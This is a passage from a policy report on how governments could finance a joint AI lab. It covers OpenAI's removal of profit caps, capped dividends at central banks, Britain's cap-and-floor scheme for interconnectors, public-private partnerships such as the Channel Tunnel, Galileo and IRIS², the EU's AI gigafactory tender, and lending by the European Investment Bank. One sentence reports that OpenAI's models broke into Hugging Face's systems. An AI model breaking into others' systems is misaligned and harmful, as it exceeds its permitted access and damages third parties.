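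None of these conditions limits what investors may earn. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state also wanted the deal to be financially fair to the nonprofit and hired the advisory firm Moelis to examine it. The officials thus let the nonprofit exchange the caps for something of fair value, but not sell control.

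Investors had reportedly demanded an end to both the caps and nonprofit control, but they accepted the removal of the caps alone. In March 2026, five months after the change, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* reports that it raised another $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. This could reassure governments that investors will accept such control, although the new investors may also doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers against them.

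The evidence on that point is mixed. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of legal advocates who opposed the change, found no sign that the nonprofit has staff to help it oversee the company. The group also doubts that safety came first in the events that led OpenAI's models to break into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI Report Card*, by other critics, notes that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors are not also on the company's board. The second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September, about six weeks before the states' deadline.

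No court has decided whether OpenAI's move away from its original structure was lawful. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026, but Fortune (2026) reports that it did so because he had sued too late. The Foundation's holdings have grown. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

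The one remaining cap helps OpenAI's shareholders by limiting the total share of revenue that the company pays Microsoft until 2030. The two companies agreed to the limit in April 2026, and GeekWire, citing The Information, gives it as 38 billion dollars. Equity investors who resist caps on their own returns still welcome caps on payments the company makes before theirs. China Daily (2026) reports that the limit could help OpenAI persuade investors to buy its shares.

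### Caps that have lasted

Central banks have capped their shareholders' dividends for generations. The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 requires American national banks to buy shares in their regional Federal Reserve Bank, and it set the dividend at 6 per cent a year. The banks cannot sell the shares. The Reserve Banks pay their expenses and dividends, keep a limited surplus, and send the rest to the US Treasury.

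The only major change to the dividend the Federal Reserve pays its member banks favoured the government. To help pay for roads, Congress passed a law in 2015 that limited the dividend for banks with more than 10 billion dollars in assets to the lower of 6 per cent and the yield on ten-year government bonds. That cut their dividend to around 2 per cent at first. The American Bankers Association sued, and a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2019. The banks had little choice but to stay, since national banks must be members. Investors in a joint lab would be free to refuse, so they would ask for protection against a later cut to their cap.

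The Swiss National Bank limits its dividend to 6 per cent of its share capital of 25 million francs, so it can pay out at most 1.5 million francs a year. Private investors can buy the shares on the stock exchange, but anyone outside the public sector can vote with at most 100 of them. The bank made a profit of about 80 billion francs in 2024 and paid 15 francs a share, as it does in any good year. If it closed, shareholders would receive the nominal value of their shares and some interest. The cap has lasted despite such profits because the bank does not need its shareholders' money and will probably never ask them for more.

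Britain's cap-and-floor scheme is closer to what a joint lab would need, because it gets private firms to build something expensive. The energy regulator Ofgem runs it for interconnectors, the undersea cables that carry electricity between Britain and its neighbours. Their owners earn money from the difference between power prices at the two ends, which is hard to predict. If a cable's revenue drops below a floor, consumers make up the shortfall, and if it rises above a cap, they receive the excess. Suppose the floor is 50 million pounds a year and the cap is 80 million. An owner whose revenue averages 30 million a year over a five-year assessment period would receive 20 million a year from consumers, while one averaging 100 million would pay them 20 million a year.

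Ofgem sets the floor to cover running costs, depreciation and roughly the interest a lender would charge. It sets the cap to allow a fair return on equity. The arrangement normally lasts 25 years. An owner can lose its floor payment for any year in which the cable is available less than 80 per cent of the time, so the owner still has a reason to maintain it.

The cap-and-floor scheme grew partly out of an earlier arrangement that had a cap but no floor. In 2007 the European Commission exempted BritNed, a cable between Britain and the Netherlands, from the usual rules on condition that its owners gave up profits above an agreed level. Developers disliked this arrangement because it limited their profits in good years without protecting them in bad ones. Ofgem added the floor, and companies have since built cables from Britain to Belgium, Norway, France and Denmark under the combined scheme.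 When power prices soared in 2022, revenues exceeded the cap, and National Grid, which part-owns several of the cables, agreed to return about 200 million pounds to consumers ahead of schedule.

The cap held in that very profitable year because the owners had received protection in exchange for it and, with the cables already built, needed no new investors. OpenAI, by contrast, expects to spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, according to SmartAsset, and would have had to renegotiate its caps with every new funder.

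### Would a treaty hold a cap more firmly?

A treaty is harder to change than a company's founding documents. OpenAI warned in its 2019 announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes", and its nonprofit could agree to new terms once investors and two state officials were satisfied. If a treaty fixed the cap for a joint lab, raising it would usually require the consent of every member, and often a vote in each parliament. Members would also watch each other, since each would lose part of its share of the remainder if the cap rose. Governments could also refuse investors and carry on, because they can raise taxes or borrow, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit had no money of its own to put into the company.

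Governments in need of money would renegotiate the cap too. The lab's budget would fall short for all of them in the same year, and each would have to choose between asking its parliament for billions now and giving up profits that might come in ten years, under a different government. Few finance ministers would hesitate to give up the profits. Requiring every member's consent protects the cap only if at least one member would rather pay, and a member too poor to contribute more may be the most eager to raise the cap. The Bank for International Settlements is a treaty body, and its central banks voted unanimously to rewrite its shareholders' terms when that suited them.

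The reply seems stronger where the lab has to keep raising money, but drafters can limit the damage. New investors may need better terms, but those who have already invested need no further inducement. OpenAI's recapitalisation removed the caps for both, partly because the company wanted Microsoft's agreement to the new structure. A treaty could let the lab's board set a new cap for each round, up to a ceiling, but forbid the board to raise the cap on money already invested. It would also have to deny early investors any veto over later rounds, or they could demand a higher cap in return for their consent.

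Governments could also apply the cap to the lab's computing centres, which, like power cables, can earn a modest, fairly steady income if they have customers under contract. A floor under that income would let investors accept a low cap. Chips wear out in about four years, so the cap-and-floor contract would have to be far shorter than Ofgem's 25 years or require the owner to replace them. Research on new models has no steady income to put a floor under, so its investors would go on asking for 15 times their money or for ordinary shares.

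## What happens when governments share risk with private firms through long contracts?

The British government doesn't need shares in the cables to enforce Ofgem's caps and floors, because they are terms of a regulated arrangement. Governments use the same principle more widely in public-private partnerships. Under these long contracts, private firms finance, build and run a public facility such as a road, hospital or prison.

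### How a partnership works

Suppose a government wants a road tunnel that will cost 1 billion euros. It specifies what the tunnel must do, such as how many cars an hour it must carry, and invites bids. The winning bidders might be a construction firm, a tunnel operator and an investment fund. They set up a special-purpose company, which exists only for this project, and put in 150 million euros of equity. Banks lend the company the other 850 million. The banks can normally claim only the project's income and assets, so they cannot pursue the construction firm for the debt if the tunnel fails. A loss of more than 15 per cent would wipe out the sponsors' equity and cost the banks money, so banks study the plans closely and avoid projects whose costs they cannot estimate.

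The government then grants the company a concession, the right to build and run the tunnel for perhaps 25 years. The company may earn money from tolls, so it earns less if few drivers come. Or the government may make availability payments, a regular fee for keeping the tunnel open and in good repair, however many cars use it. If the company closes a lane for a week, the government deducts money from the fee.

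The banks also sign an agreement with the government, which must warn them before cancelling the concession if the company breaks its terms. The banks may then step in and appoint another operator. They insist on this because a half-built tunnel is worth very little without the right to collect the fee. When the concession ends, the company hands the tunnel over to the government, usually for no further payment and in a condition specified in the contract.

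The government need not own shares in the company, since its control comes from the contract. It can inspect the work, withhold fees, refuse a new owner and cancel the concession after serious failures. But it has few rights over anything the contract leaves out. If it wants an extra lane on a road in year eight, it must negotiate with a company that no longer has competitors for the job. The contract also binds the government, which usually has to repay the banks and compensate the sponsors if it changes its mind and cancels.

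### The Channel Tunnel

Britain and France built the Channel Tunnel under a toll-based concession. Their Treaty of Canterbury, signed in February 1986, required the concession holder to finance the tunnel without government funds or guarantees. Eurotunnel, the private company that won the concession, sold £770 million of shares to the public in 1987 and borrowed most of the remaining money from about 200 banks.

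Despite the ban on public money, the British and French state railways agreed to buy half the tunnel's capacity and to pay a minimum charge until 2006 whatever their traffic. This gave the banks some assured income, but not nearly enough. The project cost about twice the original forecast of nearly 5 billion pounds. Eurostar trains carried fewer than 3 million passengers in 1995, their first full year, compared with a forecast of almost 16 million, and the ferries cut their fares to keep their customers. Eurotunnel stopped paying interest on most of its debt in September 1995. In a 2007 rescue, its creditors gave up more than half of the 6.2 billion pounds they were owed and took most of the company, leaving existing shareholders with about 13 per cent.

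The two governments owned no shares but kept control throughout. They appointed a commission to supervise safety and security, and its demands during construction added to the cost. In 1993 the governments settled Eurotunnel's claims against them partly by extending the concession from 55 to 65 years, and they later extended it to 99 years to help the company with its debts. The concession also bound the governments, and in 2007 an arbitration tribunal found that they had breached it by failing to protect the terminal near Calais from repeated break-ins by migrants.

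Extending the concession helped Eurotunnel at no immediate cost to either treasury, because the tunnel should last more than a century. Governments could not compensate the owner of a computing centre this way, because its chips wear out too quickly.

### Galileo

The EU tried to use a concession for Galileo, its satellite navigation system, but never signed one. In 2000 the European Commission expected the system to cost 3.3 billion euros, with the public paying 1.8 billion. EU ministers agreed in 2002 that companies should pay at least two thirds of the cost of deployment, the stage in which most of the satellites would be launched. Taxpayers would still pay for the earlier design and testing, so private money was never meant to cover half of the total.

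Three risks stood in the way of the Galileo concession, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009). The concession holder would have had to find paying customers for navigation signals when the American GPS signals were free. It would also have been responsible for faults in a system that the European Space Agency (ESA) had designed, with atomic clocks that nobody had yet tested in space. And if a wrong signal caused an accident, the victims might have claimed damages that no existing law or insurance arrangement covered.

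The Commission identified several of these difficulties early on but did not work out who could realistically bear them. It chose a concession because the member states could agree on one. The Galileo Joint Undertaking, which ran the negotiations, issued its first tender documents less than eight months after it started work and hired outside advisers only later. The bids had no firm prices and so many conditions that the negotiators could not compare them properly.

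Competition ended after the two remaining groups of bidders proposed to merge in May 2005 and the Joint Undertaking agreed, hoping for better value. It had no estimate of what the system would cost if governments bought it directly, so it could not tell whether the single offer was a good one. Member states argued for the rest of the year about which companies would belong to the merged group and where the control centres would go. The European Court of Auditors attributes 103 million euros of extra cost to the resulting delay and to the settlement, which gave Germany and Italy linked control centres instead of one main centre and a backup.

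The talks stalled early in 2007, and the EU decided to pay for deployment itself. By then the estimated total had risen to 5.6 billion euros. The failed concession explains only part of that increase. The cost of design and testing, which the public sector was already funding, rose from 1.1 to 2.1 billion, partly because the budget had no reserve for unexpected costs. Space programmes typically need a reserve of 10 to 40 per cent, but even 40 per cent would have covered less than half of the overrun.

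### IRIS²

The EU's next satellite concession gave companies much more protection. IRIS² is a planned network for secure government communications that will also sell internet connections to businesses. In December 2024 the Commission signed a 12-year concession with SpaceRISE, a group made up of the satellite operators SES of Luxembourg, Eutelsat of France and Hispasat of Spain. ESA put the budget at 10.6 billion euros, with 6.5 billion from public funds and a little over 4 billion from industry.

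SES's *SpaceRISE Signs Concession Contract to Deliver Europe’s IRIS2 Connectivity Network* (2024) lists the terms that persuaded the company's managers. Public money would pay for most of the early design and purchasing, and EU institutions and member states would be the main customers. SES would pay about half the cost of 18 satellites in medium orbit and could sell more than 90 per cent of their capacity. The Commission would pay the extra cost of early launch failures. SES expected a return of more than 10 per cent a year and could seek new terms if, for example, a delay threatened it. After a year, any party could leave if the costs, specifications or timetable had worsened too much.

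The planned one-year review took much longer. Negotiations began in January 2026 and ended on 6 August, by which time the project had grown considerably. European Spaceflight's *IRIS2 Gets Green Light With More Money and More Satellites* (2026) gives the new figures, with the financial figures from Hispasat and the number of satellites from the Commission, although Hispasat's release gives 342 satellites.

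| | December 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 290 | 348 |
| Total cost | €10.6 billion | more than €15.6 billion |
| Public money | €6.5 billion | €11.6 billion |
| Industry money | a little over €4 billion | up to €4 billion |

Governments took on essentially all of the budget increase, and their share rose from 61 to 74 per cent. The new total includes 66 satellites reserved for military and security use, which governments had added to their request, but the Commission has not said how much of the increase pays for them. The operators' separate announcements add up to more than 4 billion euros. Eutelsat (2026) promises 2.23 billion for the shared network and 1.16 billion for equipment that serves its own customers. SES would add 1.35 billion and Hispasat 600 million, for a total of about 5.3 billion.

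SES used the review to reduce its exposure, lowering its maximum contribution from 1.8 billion euros. But SES (2026) now expects only to meet its minimum return of 10 per cent, whereas in 2024 it expected to exceed that minimum. Eutelsat is taking a larger commercial risk. It hopes to earn more than 10 billion euros from its new capacity between 2032 and 2040, and the concession lets it keep using the satellites for as long as they last, even after the contract ends.

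Eutelsat also earns money long before those customers appear. Its order book includes 8.9 billion euros for designing and building IRIS², mostly between 2027 and 2031, according to Huchet and Lo Nostro's October 2026 Reuters article, *Eutelsat prévoit plus de €10 mds de CA en 2032-2040 avec Iris²*. Much of this presumably passes to manufacturers. Großwald's *IRIS² Low-Orbit Segment Goes to Contract* (2026) reports that the Belgian company Aerospacelab signed in September to build 264 satellites for 2.4 billion euros, while Airbus will build the 66 military satellites for delivery from 2029.

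The project is thus going ahead, unlike Galileo's concession, but it remains unproven, with the first launches due in 2029 and the full commercial network in low orbit only in mid-2032. Part of the public money depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034 and on national contributions. EUSPA's *Commission accelerates IRIS² deployment with enhanced security and expanded satellites network* lists 656 million euros from Poland and 500 million from Hungary. More reviews will follow, and Space Intel Report's *EU Commission, ESA and commercial partners SES, Eutelsat and Hispasat reach agreement* notes that their terms are unclear. If these reviews resemble the first, the operators may get more chances to ask for better terms after the governments have spent billions.

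### Which risks firms will take

Firms readily agree to build and run things they know how to build and run. They are much warier of demand risk, the risk that too few customers will appear. Eurotunnel's investors accepted it, relying on bad forecasts, and lost heavily. Galileo's bidders refused it. The IRIS² operators accepted it, but only for services they already sell, with governments as their main customers and public money covering most of the cost.

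Private firms also avoid technical problems with no obvious limit. A builder can price 264 satellites of a finished design, but Galileo's bidders could not price hidden faults in a design made by someone else. The European Court of Auditors compared Galileo with the partnership behind Skynet, Britain's military communications satellites. Skynet used less risky technology and had an operating record, and its sponsor, the Ministry of Defence, was experienced and provided reliable revenue.

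### Data centres and models

A joint lab's data centres would suit a partnership fairly well. Many firms have built them, a buyer can measure whether they work, and other customers would rent the chips if the lab left. The governments could pay a fee for each hour in which an agreed number of chips ran together at an agreed speed, and deduct money when fewer did. To avoid a quarrel like Galileo's over who was responsible for faults, they could start paying only after the centre had passed a standard test, so that the builder would not be held responsible for later failures in the lab's own software.

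Availability payments suit a lab that may need to pause training. If the governments stopped training for six months of safety tests, the builder would earn the same fee and have no financial reason to object. A builder paid per training run would lose income and might lobby against the pause. The treasuries would, however, keep paying for idle chips during the pause.

The contract would need stricter terms than one for a road. The operator's staff would work beside machines that hold the lab's models, so the governments would have to vet the staff and keep the software under the lab's control. The banks' right to step in could let them appoint an operator that the governments do not trust, so the parties could agree on a list of acceptable replacements before construction starts. The governments should also set a price at which they can buy the centre at any time, and a procedure for changing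 the type of chip, since a lab's needs will change much faster than a motorway's. Separate contracts would help, with one of 20 years or so for the land, buildings and power supply and another of about four years for the chips.

Few companies could build on this scale, so a merger between bidders is a real danger. The governments could split the work between several sites, forbid the winners to merge, and estimate the cost themselves before opening any bids. Using several sites would also let more member states host one, although a lab may need most of its chips in one place to train its largest models.

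Model development has almost all the features that made the Galileo negotiations fail. Nobody can specify what a frontier model must be able to do in three years, or say how many failed experiments it will take to build one. Customers may prefer a rival's model, and some developers give theirs away, as the United States does with GPS signals. If the model helped someone commit a serious crime, the victims might sue its developer, and an insurer would struggle to price that risk. A firm asked to deliver such a model for a fixed fee would either refuse or charge enough to cover the worst case.

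Private investors finance this work at OpenAI and Anthropic despite the risk. But they hold shares with no upper limit on the gains, and the companies can change their plans in response to research results. A partnership contract offers a modest return for delivering a fixed specification. Governments could still hire companies for parts of the research by reimbursing their costs and adding a fee, but would then carry the risk of cost overruns.

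A partnership could therefore cover only the chips, networking and buildings. The members would have to fund the remaining 7 billion euros in the plan by Juijn and colleagues, or roughly 200 billion dollars in Leicht's, some other way. Even for the hardware, private finance would relieve their budgets less than it does for a tunnel, because a tunnel's builders can wait 25 years for their money, while a chip's owner must recover its cost within about four. The members would still pay for most of the equipment almost as soon as they used it.

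## What has Europe's AI gigafactory plan shown so far?

The EU is testing whether companies will finance AI hardware if governments promise to buy part of what it produces. Under its AI gigafactory plan, groups of companies would build and own very large computing centres, and the EU and national governments would sign up in advance as customers. This is the closest current test of combining EU, national and private money for AI, but it finances computing centres, not a lab. The owners would rent out chips and software, and none would have to train a frontier model.

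### From a fund to a purchase contract

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced in February 2025 that the EU would mobilise 20 billion euros for gigafactories. The Commission planned a layered fund, in which the EU budget would take more of the risk than other investors. It then invited informal proposals and received 77, for 60 sites in 16 member states. The proposals were not binding, so they were weak evidence of how much money companies would put in.

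The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, runs the selection. EuroHPC JU (2025) planned to open the official call in the last quarter of that year, but the EU first needed a new law, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026). Under the regulation, the EU can either contribute to construction costs and own a matching share of the computers for at least five years, or promise to buy computing time once the centre opens. Either way, the EU may pay no more than 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must at least match its contribution. Each funder receives computing time in proportion to what it pays.

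EuroHPC JU at first told companies they could choose either option in their bids. The tender it published on 30 July 2026 offers only the purchase of computing time, with payments spread over five years from the day the centre opens. The centre must open within 18 months of signing.

The purchase option is worth less to bidders. Suppose the governments put 400 million euros into a centre. Under the construction option, the company could have the money while it was buying chips. Under the purchase option, it would receive 80 million a year for five years. If the company pays 10 per cent a year for its capital, the centre takes 18 months to build and each payment comes at the end of a year of operation, those payments are worth about 263 million euros on the day the company signs. The purchase option also means that the governments pay nothing for a centre that never opens and own no ageing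 chips afterwards.

### The sums for one large project

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) provide for four medium-sized projects and three large ones. The EU could buy up to 500 million euros of computing time from each medium-sized project and up to 1 billion from each large one, for a total of up to 5 billion. National governments would match this, and EuroHPC JU (2026) expects the combined 10 billion to attract more than 20 billion of private investment. Czech reporters describe the 10 billion as half of the public money first promised, but the comparison is loose because the original 20 billion was to come from several sources.

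Each project would grow in two phases. EuroHPC measures size in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Jupiter, the most powerful of the EU's existing public AI computers, has about 24,000. The table gives the terms for a large project and the amount it would have to spend on equipment to receive the full public sum.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU purchases | €200 million | up to €800 million | up to €1 billion |
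| Matching national purchases | €200 million | up to €800 million | up to €1 billion |
| Equipment cost needed to earn both | €1.2 billion | €4.7 billion | €5.9 billion |
| Minimum size in H100-equivalents | 40,000 | 60,000 more | 100,000 |
| Equipment cost per H100-equivalent at that size | €29,000 | €78,000 | €59,000 |

A consortium must spend 5.9 billion euros on equipment to earn the full 2 billion, which is 34 per cent of that spending. It must also pay for land, buildings, power supply and running costs, none of which count towards the limit.

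A project of the minimum size would probably earn much less. It would have to spend 78,000 euros on each H100-equivalent it added in the second phase, whereas the 2024 budget by Juijn and colleagues comes to about 61,000 euros a chip, including buildings. EuroHPC estimates that one gigafactory needs an investment of 4 to 5 billion euros or more. If a 5-billion-euro project spent 4 billion on equipment, governments would buy at most 1.36 billion euros of computing time, equal to 27 per cent of the 5 billion. By comparison, governments now cover 74 per cent of the cost of the IRIS² satellite network.

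The EU has committed money only for the first phase, 1 billion euros across all seven projects. The other 4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which the member states and the European Parliament have yet to agree, and on the EU setting up a successor to EuroHPC. Bidders must still submit a binding plan for the second phase. A large site needs 20 to 50 megawatts of power at first and at least 150 later. The companies can wait until the second-phase money arrives to buy the extra chips, and then have a year to install them, but they must show where the land and electricity will come from before the money arrives.

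### What a lender can count on

In the first phase of a large project, the governments' contract would guarantee 80 million euros a year once the centre opened. The equivalent of 40,000 H100 chips, running all year, supplies about 350 million chip-hours. At 2 euros an hour, the governments would be buying 40 million chip-hours, or 11 per cent of the total. The centre would earn 80 million euros a year with no other customers, and about 390 million if it also sold half of the remaining hours at the same price.

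The equipment costs 1.2 billion and wears out in about four years, so the public contract alone cannot repay a loan for it. An availability payment would cover the whole facility, but this contract leaves the company to sell nearly nine tenths of the hours, so the bank has to judge whether other customers will buy them.

EuroHPC also wants some of the benefit back through lower prices. It expects bidders to offer the discounts that large long-term customers usually get, and it favours lower prices when ranking bids. Prices in the second phase may not rise above the first-phase level for the same performance. Larger discounts give taxpayers better value but make the contract less useful to the company as a source of finance.

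### Who may own, run and use the centres

The governments would own no shares in a gigafactory and would rely on conditions in the contract. Each consortium must name a Coordinator, a European-controlled company that leads the project and signs on behalf of its partners. A foreign investor counts as controlling the Coordinator if it could exercise decisive influence, even if it never does. A veto over the budget or the business plan may be enough, as may a loan that lets the lender extract concessions on strategy. EuroHPC also traces ownership through every layer. In one example from its guidance, European companies and a European citizen directly hold 80 per cent of a firm, but the firm fails the control test because foreign owners ultimately control 60 per cent.

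Many of the protections that venture funds and lenders normally ask for could therefore disqualify a Coordinator if a foreign investor held them. But the test doesn't apply to every partner. Companies from any OECD country, including the United States, may join a consortium, and the Coordinator may be just one shareholder in the project company. KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI industry association, had asked EuroHPC to exclude any consortium in which a non-European cloud giant held a dominant or controlling position. The final rules bar such a company from leading a consortium but let it own a large part of one.

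The regulation also gives a veto to a public body made up of the Commission and the countries that fund the centre. This body must approve any change of ultimate ownership, major financial restructuring, removal of critical assets from the EU or significant change of purpose. Unlike E.ON and RWE at Urenco, gigafactory investors know about this veto before they invest, so they can allow for it in their offers.

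The rules for users are looser. Each centre must keep its operating data in the EU, and qualified staff in the EU must run its core systems. But large customers, including American cloud companies, may rent part of a centre and run their own services there outside these sovereignty rules. The centre must still screen users across its whole capacity, including the part that a cloud company resells, and the public body must approve any foreign access agreement that raises security concerns.

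Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the customers large enough to make a centre profitable will probably include the companies whose dominance the plan is supposed to reduce. Open Future, a digital-policy think tank, cites the Commission's own analysis of the data-centre market, which found that operators were leasing new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts repay the investment sooner. EuroHPC does require bidders to plan for a wider range of European customers over time. Until bidders find those customers, a cloud company that rents half of a centre will have leverage over its owner without holding any shares. The chips will also be American, as *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) notes, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the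 supply.

### Missing bids and moving deadlines

The first deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported in October that EuroHPC had moved it to 3 December and that, according to sources close to the process, no bids had arrived. The lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline proves little, since a consortium gains nothing by submitting early, and the later delays are more informative.

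On 5 November, EuroHPC moved the deadline for the medium-sized projects to 4 February 2027 because some member states needed more time to finish their budget procedures and commit their money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). In late November it also moved the deadline for the large projects from 3 to 30 December, which El Derecho reports was to give bidders time to prepare.

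Several groups are still preparing bids. The Spanish group combines the national and Catalan governments with Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, the telecoms company Telefónica and the AI firm Multiverse Computing. In Germany, the construction group Hochtief has lost two partners, the telecoms company Vodafone and the cloud provider Ionos, according to Presse Augsburg's *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen KI-Rechenzentren-Konsortium*, which cites three insiders quoted by the newspaper Handelsblatt. None of the companies would comment, so their reasons are unknown. Hochtief will find it harder to convince a bank that it can fill a centre without Vodafone and Ionos, because both already sell digital services to businesses.

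The Czech bidder, České Radiokomunikace, is already building a data centre near Prague. e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* reports that the centre will operate even if the company loses the competition. The public purchase would therefore decide only whether the company expands the centre into a gigafactory. According to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*, the company has signed agreements with Multiverse Computing and the German firm Polarise, which together want to take tens of megawatts. The company's manager for the project complained to Lupa.cz that another unexpected delay looked unprofessional and that companies needed predictable rules.

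### Is there enough demand?

Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* carries a news site's report in which three participants in the process express doubts. Their main worry is that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They also say that the advertised public share of 34 per cent is misleading because it leaves out buildings, staff and electricity, and that they cannot rely on money from a budget that does not exist yet. The arithmetic above supports both points about money.

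Another of their complaints seems to rest on a misunderstanding. They object that the tender divides computing equally between training models and running them, although customers now use about 70 per cent of computing to run models. The equal split, which applies to the medium-sized projects, is between software platforms for developers and ready-made AI services. It also covers only the computing time that the governments buy, so the companies can sell the rest however they like.

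Deutsche Telekom has better evidence of demand than most bidders, but it is also hesitating. Its AI data centre in Munich opened in February 2026 and was full seven months later, with customers such as Siemens and Daimler Truck. According to Deutsche Telekom's *AI demand rises* (2026), the company will spend nearly 250 million euros to expand the centre to 20 megawatts. Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, praised it as an investment made without public money. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, has set conditions for joining the gigafactory competition because he expects the tender's terms to leave too much capacity unused.

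These positions are consistent. Telekom roughly doubled its centre to 20 megawatts after customers had filled the first half. The seven gigafactories would together need at least 930 megawatts when complete. Demand that fills a small centre in seven months may be far too little to fill seven large ones, and Telekom can keep adding capacity as customers arrive.

The Commission argues that waiting for customers keeps Europe behind, because European developers lack the large-scale computing they need to train big models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called access to such computing "a strategic necessity for Europe", according to Quartz (2026). The Commission says that the gigafactories and its 19 smaller AI centres together would more than double the EU's AI computing capacity. It also hopes that steady orders will help European chip designers.

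Open Future replies that this is a bet on the kind of AI Europe will want, as well as the amount. If European firms mostly adapt existing models for factories or offices, they may not need centres built to train the largest ones. The Commission may still be right that some demand will appear only after the computing capacity is built. But a company that borrows to build a gigafactory has to repay the bank within a few years, and the tender gives it little protection if that demand takes ten years to appear.

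### If the customer were a joint lab

The current gigafactory contract would not suit a joint lab. When a public user needs most of a centre's chips at once for a large training run, the operator only has to do its best to provide them. The minimum requirements don't include handling classified information. A large gigafactory is required to have only about a thirtieth of the computing power of the 3 million chips in Leicht's plan, even if those chips were no better than H100s. The regulation lets the EU give free computing time to projects that build open frontier models, chosen through a competition, but the winners would have to share the EU's hours with universities, public bodies and small companies.

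A lab could solve the builders' main problem by buying all of the centre's computing time. At 2 euros an hour, the 350 million hours would cost 700 million euros a year, almost nine times what the governments would pay in the first phase of a large gigafactory. A buyer that large could negotiate a lower price, and banks would lend far more readily against a contract that covered every chip. But the treasuries would carry all the demand risk and would owe the money even if the lab closed.

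The members could commit to only part of the capacity, perhaps 60 per cent, and let the operator sell the rest. This would cost them less, but outside customers would be running their software in the same building as the lab's unreleased models, and the lab couldn't use every chip for one training run until those customers left. Putting the customers in separate halls would reduce the security risk, but the lab would still have to wait.

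The members would also have to commit their money for longer than EuroHPC can. EuroHPC can commit only what the current EU budget contains, so its bidders have a firm contract for only a fifth of the EU purchases they might eventually receive. Before any company had to order chips, a treaty could bind the members to keep paying throughout the chips' working life.

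## How far can development banks stretch public money?

Development banks already raise large sums backed by member governments' treaty promises to pay later. The largest in Europe is the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's own lender. The *EIB Group 2025 Key Figures Summary* puts the bank's paid-in capital at 22 billion euros, yet its outstanding loans exceed 450 billion. Most of the difference is borrowed money. Governments can also stretch public money within a project by promising to take the first losses so that other lenders will join. A joint lab could use both methods, but they work best when a bank has thousands of borrowers, and the lab would be a single borrower.

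### Borrowing against governments' promises

The 27 EU member states own the European Investment Bank. By the end of 2024 they had subscribed 248.8 billion euros of capital but paid only 9 per cent of it, according to the bank's *Financial Report 2024* (2025). The rest is callable capital, which the states must pay if the bank needs it to meet its obligations. This duty is part of the EU treaties, which take precedence over national law. Investors who buy the bank's bonds therefore run little risk, so the bank can borrow cheaply, add a small margin and lend the money on. Public shareholders in Africa's Trade and Development Bank make the same kind of promise.

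| EIB, end of 2024 | € billion |
|---|---|
| Capital the states have paid in | 22.2 |
| Reserves and that year's profit | 61.4 |
| Callable capital | 226.6 |
| Money borrowed | 442.9 |
| Loans paid out | 457.1 |

The EIB's reserves are nearly three times what its member states have paid in. The bank has made a profit every year since 1958 and keeps the profits. A new bank that governments founded for AI would start without such reserves.

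Until March 2025, the EIB's statute capped its loans and guarantees at 250 per cent of subscribed capital plus reserves and some smaller items. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/504* (2025) removed the number from the statute and let the bank's governors, who are government ministers, set it by unanimous vote. They had already chosen 290 per cent. On the end-2024 figures, the change raised the ceiling from about 775 billion euros to about 900 billion, before a deduction for the bank's shareholdings. Most of the base for this calculation is callable capital, so most of the permitted lending is backed by money that governments have promised but not paid.

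If a lab's members copied these proportions in a bank that lent the lab 30 billion euros, they would subscribe 10.3 billion and pay in only 0.9 billion. But if the lab failed and the bank recovered half of its loan, the loss would be 15 billion. The members would owe at most the 10.3 billion they had subscribed, and the bondholders would lose the rest. Bond buyers would foresee this and demand either a much higher interest rate or more callable capital. To make the bonds safe even if the bank recovered nothing, the members would have to promise the whole 30 billion, which amounts to guaranteeing the loan themselves.

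The EIB can borrow heavily against a small amount of capital because its borrowers rarely fail at the same time. At the end of 2024, only 0.06 per cent of its loan portfolio was more than 90 days overdue. Its largest sectors are transport and energy, and it also lends through other banks to many small companies. The members could ask the EIB for the 30 billion, but the bank would then be risking more than a third of its paid-in capital, reserves and profit on one client. EU rules normally stop a commercial bank from risking more than a quarter of its core capital on one client, unless it holds good security or a guarantee.

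### Taking the first losses

A first-loss guarantee makes a lender's loans safer by absorbing losses up to a set limit. Suppose a bank lends 10 million euros to each of 100 companies, a billion in total, and expects to lose 40 million, or 120 million in a very bad year. If a treasury agrees to absorb the first 120 million of losses, the bank can treat the loans as nearly safe, and each public euro at risk supports about 8 euros of lending. If the bank instead lent the whole billion to one lab, whose failure could cost it 600 million, the treasury would have to cover the first 600 million, and each public euro would support only 1.67 euros of lending.

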